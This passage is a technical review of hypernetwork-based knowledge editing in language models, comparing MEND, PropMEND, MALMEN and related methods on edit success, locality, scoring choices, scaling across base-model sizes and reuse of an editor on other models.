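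Most of MEND's scores come from validation edits that were new to the editor but were generated by the same procedure as its training edits. An edit success of 0.98 on zsRE therefore means that MEND handles new questions with the same sort of rewording it saw in training. Mitchell and colleagues also corrected some real errors in T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights. The model answered "Donald Trump" to "Who is the president of the USA?" and "David Rice Atchison", a nineteenth-century senator, to "Who is the US president?" Editing the answer to the first question changed both answers to Joe Biden, and the model still named Emmanuel Macron as the president of France.

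Another edit was meant to make the model name Skidmore, Owings & Merrill as the designer of the Burj Khalifa. The edited model did so when asked "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?", but it still answered "Jumeirah Group" to "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" Mitchell and colleagues call this under-generalisation, meaning that an edit fails to change an answer it should change. This is a mild case, because the second question is clumsy and doesn't mention design.

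Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with a cache of stored edits. The cache did as well as MEND on ordinary zsRE, so that test can't show whether MEND has learned to do more than recognise nearly identical questions. On the harder version of zsRE, MEND scored 0.66 and the cache 0.32, although MEND still failed on about a third of it.

The published edit success figures seem to count only rewordings of each edit, which makes them stricter than the measure's definition suggests. Edit success is defined as an average over the edit itself and its rewordings. A cache always returns the stored answer to the exact question it stored, so with one rewording per edit it should score at least 0.5, but it scored 0.001 on the continuation task.

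### Similar questions with different answers

Over-generalisation is the opposite failure, in which an edit changes the answer to a related but distinct question. The question about the vice president of Mexico was one example. T5-large produced three more, shown here with the related questions whose answers did not change.

| Edit | Answers that stayed the same | Answers that changed wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
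| Maker of the Astra: Mahindra → Opel | Mustang, Model S, Wrangler | F-150 (Ford → Opel), Golf (Volkswagen → Opel) |
| Artist who recorded *Thriller*: Madonna → Michael Jackson | *Dark Side of the Moon*, *Bridge over Troubled Water*, *Hotel California* | *Back in Black* (AC/DC → Michael Jackson) |
| Designer of the Burj Khalifa: Herbert Baker → Skidmore, Owings & Merrill | Eiffel Tower, Empire State Building, Sydney Opera House | none |

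Mitchell and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so three failures in twelve is not an error rate.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain which answers changed. All the car questions have the form "What car company makes the …?", and the Mustang and the F-150 are both Fords, yet only the answer for the F-150 changed to Opel. In the music example, only the question that went wrong asked for a "band" instead of an "artist". The model's confidence before the edit may explain the difference. Suppose the edit raises the score for Opel by 3 on every question about car makers. If Ford led Opel by 5 for the Mustang but by only 2 for the F-150, only the second answer would change. Similarly, most of KnowledgeEditor's mistaken changes on fact-checking affected claims the model was already unsure about. The published MEND examples give the answers without their probabilities, so we can't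 use them to test this explanation.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the randomly drawn locality examples, which would rarely include another car. They suggest a different locality loss or a search for harder examples, such as a question about the F-150 paired with the Astra edit. Harder examples might also make the editor less likely to carry an edit over to real rewordings, so a test of this approach would have to measure performance on both rewordings and related but separate questions.

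The same weakness affects tests of locality. Meng and colleagues describe a more demanding test in which an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player and the model must then say which sport Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play. CounterFact includes prompts of this kind, but their zsRE test uses one randomly chosen unrelated fact per edit. After their own method, MEMIT, made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, accuracy on random zsRE facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent, while accuracy on CounterFact's related subjects fell by about ten points. The comparison isn't exact, because the zsRE edits were true and the CounterFact edits false, and the two tests score answers differently. It still suggests that good locality on random questions is weak evidence that an edit leaves related subjects unchanged.

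### Edits from another data set

*PropMEND* tests how well MEND transfers between data sets. One MEND editor for Llama-3.2-1B was trained on zsRE with the original settings, and another on RippleEdit with rewordings written by GPT-4o. Both then made edits from RippleEdit. On questions whose answer appears word for word in the edit, the model's accuracy was 11.6 per cent before editing, 64.5 per cent with the zsRE editor and 63.5 per cent with the RippleEdit editor. Training on a different data set apparently did not reduce accuracy here, but the two editors also changed different layers, which could have hidden a small effect of the data.

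On Controlled RippleEdit, the data set of invented stories that *PropMEND* introduces, an editor trained on the stories did worse than the zsRE editor. The locality test uses simple questions about real things mentioned in the story, such as the currency of the United States. The unedited Qwen-2.5-1.5B model answered 91.2 per cent of them correctly, compared with 87.1 per cent after edits by the zsRE editor and 58.3 per cent after edits by the editor trained on the stories. The editor trained on the stories was also slightly worse on questions about the new facts (9.1 against 12.3 per cent).

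MEND's random locality examples do little to protect facts so close to the edit, but that can't be the whole cause. When PropMEND was trained on rewordings, as MEND is, and edited the same five layers, accuracy on the simple questions stayed at 89.9 per cent. When it kept its own questions but learned only from the answer tokens of the new fact, as MEND does, accuracy was 92.4 per cent. Neither feature alone caused the damage. The cause might be the two combined, or that each story had to be given to MEND as three separate edits and applied together. Either way, retraining an editor on the kind of data it will be used on does not guarantee better edits.

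Unfamiliar edits can also upset MEND's normalisation, because the averages from its practice edits may not suit edits from another field. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that keep updating these averages as new edits arrive. Its own method, StableEdit, has no trained editor network. It sets the initial averages in a short warm-up on practice edits, then normalises the output gradients and finds each weight change by solving a regression problem. When the warm-up used medical edits and was followed by 20,000 zsRE edits to a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, success on the edits themselves was 87.6 per cent, compared with 87.4 per cent for a warm-up that matched the later edits. After so many edits, a short warm-up should have little influence on the averages. The result shows how quickly normalisation can adapt, but a trained network would still apply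 the rule it had learned from its practice edits.

### Training an editor on the consequences of a fact

Suppose an edit records that Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK, and a user then asks what year the prime minister was born or which party the prime minister belongs to. Even if the base model could give both facts about Starmer, the edited model may answer with facts about his predecessor. MEND's training does not prevent this, because its loss rewards the new answer only on rewordings of the edit. PropMEND keeps MEND's editor network and locality loss but changes the rest of the training in three ways.

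The first change is to the loss in the outer loop, which checks the edited model. Each practice edit comes with $P$ questions $q_i$ about consequences of the new fact, and their answers $a_i$. The loss for edit success becomes

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\theta_e}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

In the Starmer example, $L_e$ is low if the edited model gives high probability to "1962" for the year of birth and to "Labour Party" for the party.

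The inner loop, which computes the gradient for the editor, changes as well. MEND needs a question and an answer, and computes its loss on the answer alone. PropMEND takes any text $f$ that states the fact and uses the ordinary loss of language-model training,

$$L_{\mathrm{inner}} = -\log p_\theta(f),$$

which covers the prediction of every token in the text. A user can therefore supply a sentence or a short story as it stands, without turning it into questions.

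The third change moves the edit to lower layers. MEND usually edits the top three layers, which are layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.2-1B, counting from 0. The smaller version of PropMEND edits layers 10 to 12. A plausible reason this helps is that a question about the prime minister's birth year takes two steps. The model has to get from "prime minister of the UK" to Starmer, then from Starmer to 1962. If the edit supplies Starmer only in the last layers, few or no layers remain for the second step.

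In both training and use, the editor receives only the gradient for the text of the new fact, not the questions. It could still learn to make the edited model say "1962" in two ways. It could connect the office to Starmer and rely on the base model for his birth year, which would also work for people who weren't in the training data. Or it could learn during training that edits about Starmer go with the answer 1962, and write that answer into the weights. Both lower the loss equally, so only tests on facts that weren't in the training data can distinguish them.

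### Accuracy on RippleEdit

RippleEdit has four types of question whose answers should reflect an edit and two types whose answers should not change. The *PropMEND* experiments tested 500 edits on a Llama-3.2-1B model that had some extra training to give short answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The last column leaves out the few unaffected facts whose answers also appear in the edit.

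| Method | Answer stated in the edit | Answer not stated in the edit | Facts that should not change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| MEND, trained on RippleEdit | 63.5 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
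| PropMEND, 3 layers | 71.1 | 19.3 | 32.0 |
| PropMEND, 12 layers | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

MEND and continued pretraining both teach the model to repeat a new fact, but they make it slightly worse at questions whose answers are not in the text of the edit. PropMEND raises accuracy on those questions from 9.2 to 22.4 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for MEMIT.

PropMEND exactly matches the model that has the new fact in its prompt, but that model is a weak baseline. It gave the right answer in only 36.7 per cent of cases where the prompt contained it, so a model of this size evidently makes poor use of prompts. Many of the questions also concern obscure people and places. If the model hasn't learned who Starmer's siblings are, an edit about his new office won't enable it to name the prime minister's siblings.

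Some of PropMEND's gain seems unrelated to the new fact. In the last column, accuracy on facts that should not change rose from 27.7 to 35.4 per cent, although an edit about one fact would not be expected to improve answers about others. The editor was trained on thousands of RippleEdit questions, so its weight changes probably also adapt the model to questions of this style. That could account for part of the 13-point gain on the consequences too. Researchers could measure that part by applying an edit about some other fact and then asking the same questions.

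### How scoring affects the results

Of the 2,959 questions whose answers should reflect the edit, 1,373 have their answer in the text of the edit, so a model can get these right by copying. Across all the questions, MEND trained on zsRE scores 34 per cent and the unedited model 10 per cent, but the whole gain comes from repeating answers stated in the edit. A reader who saw only the pooled scores would wrongly conclude that MEND more than triples the model's ability to draw consequences.

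RippleEdit's original scoring has two further weaknesses. It counts an answer as correct if the right words occur anywhere in the question or the model's output, so a model can earn credit for words that were already in the question. It also removes questions based on whether the edit succeeded and whether the model knew the facts needed to answer. Though sensible in purpose, this filter gives each model a different set of questions, and a method that fails on the difficult edits may get an easier test. *PropMEND* reports its main results without the filter and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the model's answers, which allows for differences in wording but introduces GPT-4o-mini's own errors.

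CounterFact's criterion is lenient because it requires only that the new answer become more probable than the old one, and the model may output neither. For example, an edit meant to change Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball counts as a success if "baseball" gets a probability of 3 per cent and "basketball" 2 per cent, even if "golf" has 40 per cent and is what the model would output. The zsRE test that Meng and colleagues use is stricter because the new answer must be the model's most probable output.

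Scores for longer answers also depend on whether the model has to generate the whole answer itself. In the *PropMEND* tests, the model generates up to 20 tokens on its own. A more lenient procedure, called teacher forcing, supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer and tests only the model's prediction of the next one. A model that would have named Enrique Peña Nieto as president of Mexico can then miss the first token of "Andrés Manuel López Obrador" and still get the remaining tokens right, because it is given the correct earlier tokens at each step. Averaging the score over tokens makes such an edit look mostly successful, even though a user who asks the question gets the wrong name.

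### New entities and new relations

Controlled RippleEdit avoids obscure facts and lets researchers vary how familiar a test is. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., spent most of his adult life in South Korea, and retired to China. The model must then name the currency of his birth country. Jacobson is invented, so he is new in every test. The entities are the countries and other real things in the stories, and the relations are properties such as currency, language and capital. The data set uses 38 relations and 189 entities of seven types, including people, species and organisations, chosen so that language models know most of the facts involved. The base model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, received extra training on 500 questions about such facts.

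The four test sets differ in whether their entities, their relations, both or neither appeared during the editor's training. The figures are the percentages of two-step questions answered correctly.

| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Story placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
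| Continued pretraining, all weights | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND, 163 million weights | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, 3.4 billion weights | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

Harder questions account for only part of the drop. Between the first test and the last, the prompted model's accuracy falls from 63.1 to 51.9 per cent, while the smaller PropMEND editor's falls from 64.0 to 17.7. The smaller editor improves on the unedited model as much as the prompt does when the entities and relations are both familiar, about half as much when one of them is new, and a fifth as much when both are.

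PropMEND learns something general. If a country was absent from the editor's training data, the editor could not have stored that country's currency. When the edited model names the currency correctly, that knowledge must come from the base model, and the editor must have connected Jacobson to the country. MEND and continued pretraining hardly ever achieve this.

The larger editor, trained on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000, seems to rely much more on stored answers. After its edits, the model answered 98.5 per cent of the familiar two-step questions. On the simple questions, such as the currency of the United States, it scored 91.2 per cent before editing and 96.0 per cent afterwards. If the edit added only Jacobson's birthplace, the model would still have to supply the currency, and should not do so more reliably in a two-step question than in a simple one. The editor most likely supplies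 some of the currencies itself.

The editor had ample opportunity to learn the facts it needed during training. With three entities per story and at most 189 to choose from, each entity appears more than 470 times on average in 30,000 stories. The test stories are new, but their questions rely on those same facts. The score of 98.5 per cent therefore shows that an editor can learn a limited set of facts and attach them to a new character, but not that it has learned to propagate edits in general.

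When both entities and relations were new, the larger editor scored 17.8 per cent and the smaller one 17.7. The test had only 447 questions, so chance could move either figure by about 2 points. A small improvement might have gone unnoticed, but a gain close to the 34.5 points seen on familiar facts would not. The extra stories reused the familiar entities and relations, so the experiment did not test whether more varied training data would help. Testing that would be more useful, because there are far fewer relations than entities. A developer could cover in advance most of the relations that users ask about, but could not cover companies and people that do not exist yet.

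Locality also suffers on unfamiliar material, where edits work less well. With familiar facts, edits by the smaller editor raised accuracy on the simple questions from 91.2 to 93.6 per cent. With new entities, accuracy fell from 89.9 to 83.0 per cent, and with both new, it fell from 91.1 to 85.8 per cent.

*PropMEND* also reports the results of removing the editor's three changes one at a time. These tests used a version that edits layers 18 to 22 of the model's 28.

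| Version | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PropMEND, layers 18 to 22 | 56.7 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| Rewordings in place of consequences | 10.6 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| Inner loss on answers only | 42.5 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Top five layers instead | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 9.9 |

The questions about consequences matter most by far. Without them, accuracy falls almost to that of the unedited model, even with the same network, layers and inner loss. Computing the inner loss on the whole text helps with familiar facts but makes no clear difference when the entities are new. The choice of layers matters in every column, and when both entities and relations are new, an editor for the top layers barely improves accuracy.

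All these tests use short answers, as did the editor's training. In a preliminary study for *PropMEND*, edits tended to make the model's writing worse when a question called for a long answer. Training only on short answers does not teach an editor to preserve the model's ability to write at length, so a change in the form of the answer may be as hard for the editor to handle as a change in the facts.

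### Whether larger hypernetworks generalise better

The results for the two PropMEND editors suggest that size helps mainly with familiar material. The most systematic evidence on size comes from hypernetworks that take text as input instead of gradients. They usually output a LoRA adapter, a low-rank matrix (the product of two thin ones) that is added to a weight matrix of the frozen base model. *vSFT* (2026), a paper on agents that update their weights in response to verbal feedback, describes earlier hypernetworks that turn documents, task descriptions or code repositories into adapters. It lists their speed as an advantage, since they can produce an adapter for an unseen task or document at once, without further training, but this does not show how good the adapter is.

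Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with the size of the hypernetwork. Their hypernetwork takes four facts written as sentences, one relevant to the question and three random, and outputs a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They explicitly exclude knowledge editing and study adding a large, fixed body of facts. Their data set has 1.25 million training questions from 39 fields, built from a knowledge graph with 822 relations, making it far more varied than the stories used for PropMEND. They held out philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering to test the hypernetwork on unfamiliar material.

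The loss followed a power law, $L = a x^b$, where $x$ is the width or depth of the hypernetwork. For width, the exponent $b$ was −0.096 on questions from familiar fields and −0.100 on the held-out ones. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.1} \approx 0.93$. The table gives the reduction in loss for each doubling, calculated from the published exponents.

| What is doubled | Familiar fields | New fields | New fields, reworded questions |
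| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width of the hypernetwork | 6.4% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Depth of the hypernetwork | 5.9% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

A larger hypernetwork helped as much in new fields as in familiar ones, unlike the larger PropMEND editor. Widening it sixteenfold, the full range tested, cut the loss on new fields by about 24 per cent, but by less than 10 per cent when GPT-4.1 had also reworded the questions. If the trend continued, halving the loss on reworded questions through width alone would take a network more than 200 million times as wide. Robustness to wording will have to come from something else, and the obvious candidate is training on reworded questions, since the original training questions all came from fixed templates.

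The contrast with PropMEND is weaker than it looks. Holding out philosophy removes many entities from training, but not necessarily the relations, because people in other fields also have places of birth and citizenships. Testing on new fields may therefore be closer to PropMEND's test with new entities, where the larger editor improved somewhat. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean many more correct answers.

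It is also unclear whether the hypernetwork received the test facts, which do not occur in the training data, during the test. Dhankhar and colleagues write that the test gives no access to the body of facts, but elsewhere that the adapter depends on the injected facts at inference time. If the hypernetwork received the test facts, the results measure how well it turns new facts into weights, which is close to what an editor does. If it did not, a lower loss could only reflect better guesses about those facts and would not be evidence about editing.

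## Larger base models and reuse of an editor on another model

A developer who moves to a larger base model can train a new editor or try to reuse the old one. Training a new editor works well on models of up to 11 billion weights. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an editor trained for one language model also works on a different one.

### Results from 82 million to 11 billion weights

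Mitchell and colleagues trained a separate editor for each of seven base models, using the same MEND settings throughout. The table gives edit success.

| Base model | Weights | Task | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | continuation | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | FEVER | 0.76 | 0.95 | >0.99 |
| BART-base | 139 million | zsRE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
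| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | continuation | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | zsRE | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | continuation | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | zsRE | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

KnowledgeEditor's edit success rate falls from 0.95 on BERT and 0.98 on BART to between 0.00 and 0.04 on the four large models. Size can't be the only cause, because KnowledgeEditor also did poorly on distilGPT-2, the smallest model. Its mask may be too coarse for large matrices, or its learning rate may not have suited these models. Its edits still changed the large models. On GPT-J, they raised perplexity by 0.068, more than twice as much as MEND's did.

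MEND scores between 0.81 and 0.89 on the large models and does not do worse as they get larger. It scores slightly higher on GPT-J than on GPT-Neo, and on T5-XXL than on T5-XL. This is encouraging because MEND changes a smaller share of the weights in a larger model. The six matrices it edits hold about 17 per cent of the weights in distilGPT-2 and 7 per cent in GPT-J.

Plain fine-tuning improves more with model size, however. Its score on zsRE rises from 0.58 with T5-XL to 0.87 with T5-XXL, and MEND's lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02. Each MEND score comes from a single random seed, so a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence that either method is better. Neither method lowered T5-XXL's accuracy on other questions by as much as 0.001. For a few edits to this model, these results give little reason to train an editor first.

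Model size may not explain why fine-tuning did better on zsRE with the larger T5 model. Fine-tuning reached 0.96 on BART-base, which is far smaller than either T5 model, so its scores don't consistently rise with size. Mitchell and colleagues found that fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. They chose different rates for different groups of models but used the same one for both T5 models, and that rate may have suited T5-XL less well.

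On the continuation task, MEND's lead in edit success also shrinks, from 0.57 on distilGPT-2 to 0.26 on GPT-Neo and 0.08 on GPT-J. But here MEND still has clearly smaller side effects, measured by the rise in perplexity shown below.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distilGPT-2 | 0.938 | 0.595 | 0.225 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.195 | 0.137 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.031 |

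In all three models, MEND raises perplexity by a quarter to a third as much as fine-tuning does. Each row uses one model and one set of texts, so the comparison between methods is fair. Comparing models down a column is harder because Mitchell and colleagues measured the small models' side effects on the data set that supplied the edits, and those of GPT-Neo and GPT-J on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages closer to those models' original training data. The fall from 0.225 to 0.031 therefore doesn't show that editing damages larger models less.

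Other differences also limit comparisons across sizes. BERT chooses between only two verdicts, and because each edit's target verdict is drawn at random, about half of the edits should target the verdict BERT already gives. BART had been trained on zsRE questions, while the T5 models had been trained on Natural Questions, which was also used to measure their loss of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the T5 models were not fully trained to answer questions. An edit might then work partly as further training on the task, which could hide some of the damage it does.

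### Newer base models

Later editors that transform gradients have moved to newer base models, but mostly not to larger ones. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2024) introduced MALMEN and tested it on models up to GPT-J. *EMSEdit* (2025), which transforms the gradient over several steps, uses GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. *PropMEND* includes experiments on single edits with MEND, but only on models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

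Wang and colleagues tested several such editors on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in their HiEdit experiments. RLEdit, one of these editors, comes from *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) and trains on long sequences of edits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 8,000 zsRE edits, made one after another to the same model.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B: edits | Llama-3-8B: rewordings | Llama-3-8B: unrelated | Gemma-2-9B: edits | Gemma-2-9B: rewordings | Gemma-2-9B: unrelated |
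| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 12.3 |
| MALMEN | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 25.2 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 32.4 |

These figures are not comparable with the single-edit scores from 2021. MEND's zero on Llama-3-8B reflects the length of the edit sequence, which it was not designed or trained for, rather than the size of the model. The scoring also appears more lenient, since it counts correct answer tokens instead of whole answers. The table does show that a trained editor can make thousands of edits to models of 8 and 9 billion weights.

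The results depend on the base model, even though Llama and Gemma are almost the same size. RLEdit scores 12 points lower on Gemma than on Llama, while HiEdit scores the same on both. HiEdit's edits raised Llama's accuracy on unrelated questions from 38.6 to 48.4 per cent but lowered Gemma's from 39.5 to 32.4. The edited facts don't easily explain the rise on Llama. As with T5, thousands of edits in the same form may have taught the model how to answer zsRE questions, which would make the locality score on Llama too favourable.

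MALMEN can work on Llama-3-8B when the sequence is short. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) used it to edit the last six of the model's 32 layers, choosing settings that made the edited model give the new answer to every prompt in the edit set. Because the settings were chosen to produce this perfect score, it is not an estimate of how often edits succeed, but it shows that the low scores above are not a general failure at this model size.

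*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports successful editing of models with 72 billion weights, the largest in the recent literature and, by their account, ten times beyond earlier practice. The method fine-tunes a carefully chosen set of weights and uses no editor network. It trains on small batches and passes through all the edits repeatedly, instead of finishing each edit before starting the next. This shows that targeted changes to very large models are possible, but not that MEND can produce them.

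### The argument for 100 billion weights

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the version of MEND that transforms only the shorter of $u$ and $\delta$ could extend to models with more than 100 billion weights.

The table shows how much this would save for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 entries between layers and 49,152 inside the feed-forward part, so $m + n = 61{,}440$. Each row gives the size of an editor with one network for each of the two matrix shapes. The first row keeps $r$ at 1,920, as in the official configuration, and the second uses full matrices.

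| Editor for GPT-3 | Both vectors | Shorter vector only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $r = 1{,}920$ | 944 million | 189 million |
| Full matrices | 15 billion | 0.6 billion |

If $r$ stays fixed, even the complete editor has only about 0.5% as many weights as GPT-3, so there is little need for the smaller version. The smaller version would be useful if larger models required a larger $r$, but there is no sign of that in the results for models with up to 11 billion weights.

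The base model is a greater obstacle. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, compared with 22 for T5-XXL. Storing GPT-3 would take at least eight of the A40 GPUs that Mitchell and colleagues used, and every training step runs the model several times. Transforming fewer vectors would not reduce the memory or computation by much.

No published work appears to have tested the smaller version on a model of this size. Later work has not adopted it for smaller models either. Tan and colleagues kept MEND's network for MALMEN, and HiEdit's network also transforms both vectors.

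### Why a trained editor fits one model

An editor network accepts vectors of a fixed length. The MEND editor for GPT-J takes a vector of 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers for each token, but GPT-Neo's vectors have 2,560 + 10,240 = 12,800, so the GPT-J editor cannot process GPT-Neo's gradients.

Matching sizes don't ensure that an editor will work on another model. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, with vectors of 4,096 entries between layers and 14,336 inside the feed-forward part. An editor for one would therefore run on the other without an error message, but it would probably make bad edits, because the same position in a vector means something different in each model.

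The reason is that the order of a network's hidden units (the entries of the vector inside the feed-forward part) is arbitrary. As Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, explain, reordering them does not change the function that a simple feed-forward network computes. Suppose a feed-forward part computes $y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which changes the order of a vector's entries. Reordering the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ in the same way gives

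$$W_1' = P^\top W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P,$$

$$W_2'\,\sigma(W_1' x) = W_2 P\,\sigma(P^\top W_1 x) = W_2 P P^\top \sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. The number of possible orders for the 16,384 hidden units in one layer of GPT-J has more than 60,000 digits. The random starting weights largely determine which order training produces.

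Suppose $W_2$ takes input from two hidden units, and the prime minister question reaches it as $u = (1, 2)$ and the Messi question as $x = (0, 2)$. The first unit responds to questions about prime ministers, and the second responds to both questions. Suppose also that the editor has learned to keep the first entry of $u$ and set the second to zero, so that $\tilde u = (1, 0)$. The edit's effect on the output for a question depends on the dot product of $\tilde u$ with that question's vector. This is 1 for the prime minister question and 0 for the Messi question, so the edit is local.

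Swapping the two units changes the questions' vectors to $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ but leaves the model's answers the same. The editor still keeps the first entry, which gives $\tilde u = (2, 0)$. Its dot product with each question's vector is now 4, so the edit moves the answer about Messi as far as the answer about the prime minister.

Someone who knew the new order could repair the editor exactly by reordering its weights and normalisation averages in the same way. Two separately trained models can't be matched exactly like this, because their units may respond to different things as well as being in a different order.

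### Editors that work in any order

An editor is equivariant if reordering the units in its input reorders its output in the same way, so its edits don't depend on the order of the units. In *GradMetaNet*, Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) design a network around this property for processing gradients. They consider KnowledgeEditor and MEND unsuitable for use with different models because neither is equivariant.

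Their network uses the same rank-1 factoring as MEND but treats all hidden units alike. If $x_j$ contains the numbers for unit $j$, including its value and its gradient, a simple layer with this property is

$$x_j' = M_1 x_j + M_2 \sum_k x_k.$$

The sum is the same in any order, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the same for every unit, so swapping two units just swaps their results. The number of weights in $M_1$ and $M_2$ doesn't depend on the number of units, which in principle also removes the need for matching sizes.

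Such an editor cannot learn in advance that a particular position responds to prime ministers, whereas MEND can learn this in training. In the example, the editor cannot tell from the vector $(1, 2)$ alone that the second unit also responds to the Messi question. It needs other inputs for that. Given the vectors for both questions, it has the values 1 and 0 for the first unit and 2 and 2 for the second, so it can tell the units apart whatever their order. Gelberg and colleagues also process gradients from several inputs together, and they prove that a single averaged gradient is not enough for some calculations of this kind.

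Gelberg and colleagues tested editing on small networks that each represent one image from MNIST or CIFAR10, so one editor had to work on many sets of weights. GradMetaNet improved on the best earlier results by up to 22.5 per cent. They also applied it to transformer language models, but to speed up training, not to edit facts. Their results show that an editor can be reused across small networks of the same kind, which is still far from an editor that works on both Llama and Mistral.

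A fixed formula can have the same property. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, normalise the layer input and output gradient for each edit, then compute the weight change by least squares. With one row for each edit in $H$ (the layer inputs) and $V$ (the scaled output gradients), the change is

$$\Delta\theta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V.$$

Reordering the hidden units replaces $H$ with $HP$, and the formula then gives $P^\top \Delta\theta$, the same change in the new order. The normalisation averages come from the edits made to the model itself, so they cause no difficulty. Gu and colleagues tested the method on six base models without training an editor for any of them. The method is easy to move to a new model because it needs no training, but the formula has not been tuned on practice edits to favour changes that carry over to rewordings and leave other answers alone.

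### One editor for several models

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that one MEND editor could in theory be trained once and used on several base models, whereas editable training must be repeated for each model because it changes the model's own weights. They do not describe how to train a shared editor, and there appears to be no published test of one on several language models.

MEND's design gives some reason to think that models could share an editor. The hidden units of different layers have no common order, yet one network edits several layers of distilGPT-2 almost as well as a separate network for each layer. That one network has separate scales and offsets for each layer. A shared editor could likewise have separate scales, offsets and normalisation averages for each model, provided the models' weight matrices had the same shapes. This supports training one editor on several models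 together, but not applying it to a model it was not trained on.

Training one editor jointly for several models would not automatically save time. Much of the computation goes into running the base model, and an editor for five models has to be trained on all five. The computation per model falls only if training on one model reduces the number of training edits needed on the others. An experiment to test this would have to compare the shared editor with separate editors given the same total amount of training.

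Reusing an editor is more promising between fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and leaves the units in their original positions, where many probably keep similar roles. An editor trained for the original might therefore work on a version adapted for, say, medical questions. There appears to be no published test of this either, although it would take little compute. For example, the *PropMEND* experiments first trained Llama-3.2-1B further on short answers and then edited the result, so the same editor could be tried on the original Llama.

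The closest evidence is discouraging. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* describes KnowledgeEditor, MEND and MALMEN as "strictly tied to the weights of the starting model", and Tan and colleagues write that such editors need retraining after a few updates. *TamEdit* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) retrains MEND and MALMEN for each new edit in its comparison. This evidence is indirect, because in these cases the editor itself had changed the model, often in the same matrices it edits. Fine-tuning may change those matrices less than editing does, or it may change the model as a whole more.

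*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* edits a model first and then tests whether the edits survive fine-tuning. An edit could survive even if the editor no longer worked on the fine-tuned model, or be lost even if the editor still worked. A direct test of editor reuse would apply one editor to versions of a model with increasing amounts of fine-tuning. The editor would be tested unchanged, then with new normalisation averages, and then after brief further training. If new averages were enough, a developer could reuse the editor after running the fine-tuned model on a sample of practice edits.

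## Making many edits at once

A developer with a thousand corrections would like to apply them all in a single weight change. MEND adds up the separate changes, which works for a few dozen edits at most. MALMEN uses the same editor network but computes one weight change that gives each edit nearly the effect it would have had alone, which extends the method to thousands of edits.

### Adding up separate weight changes

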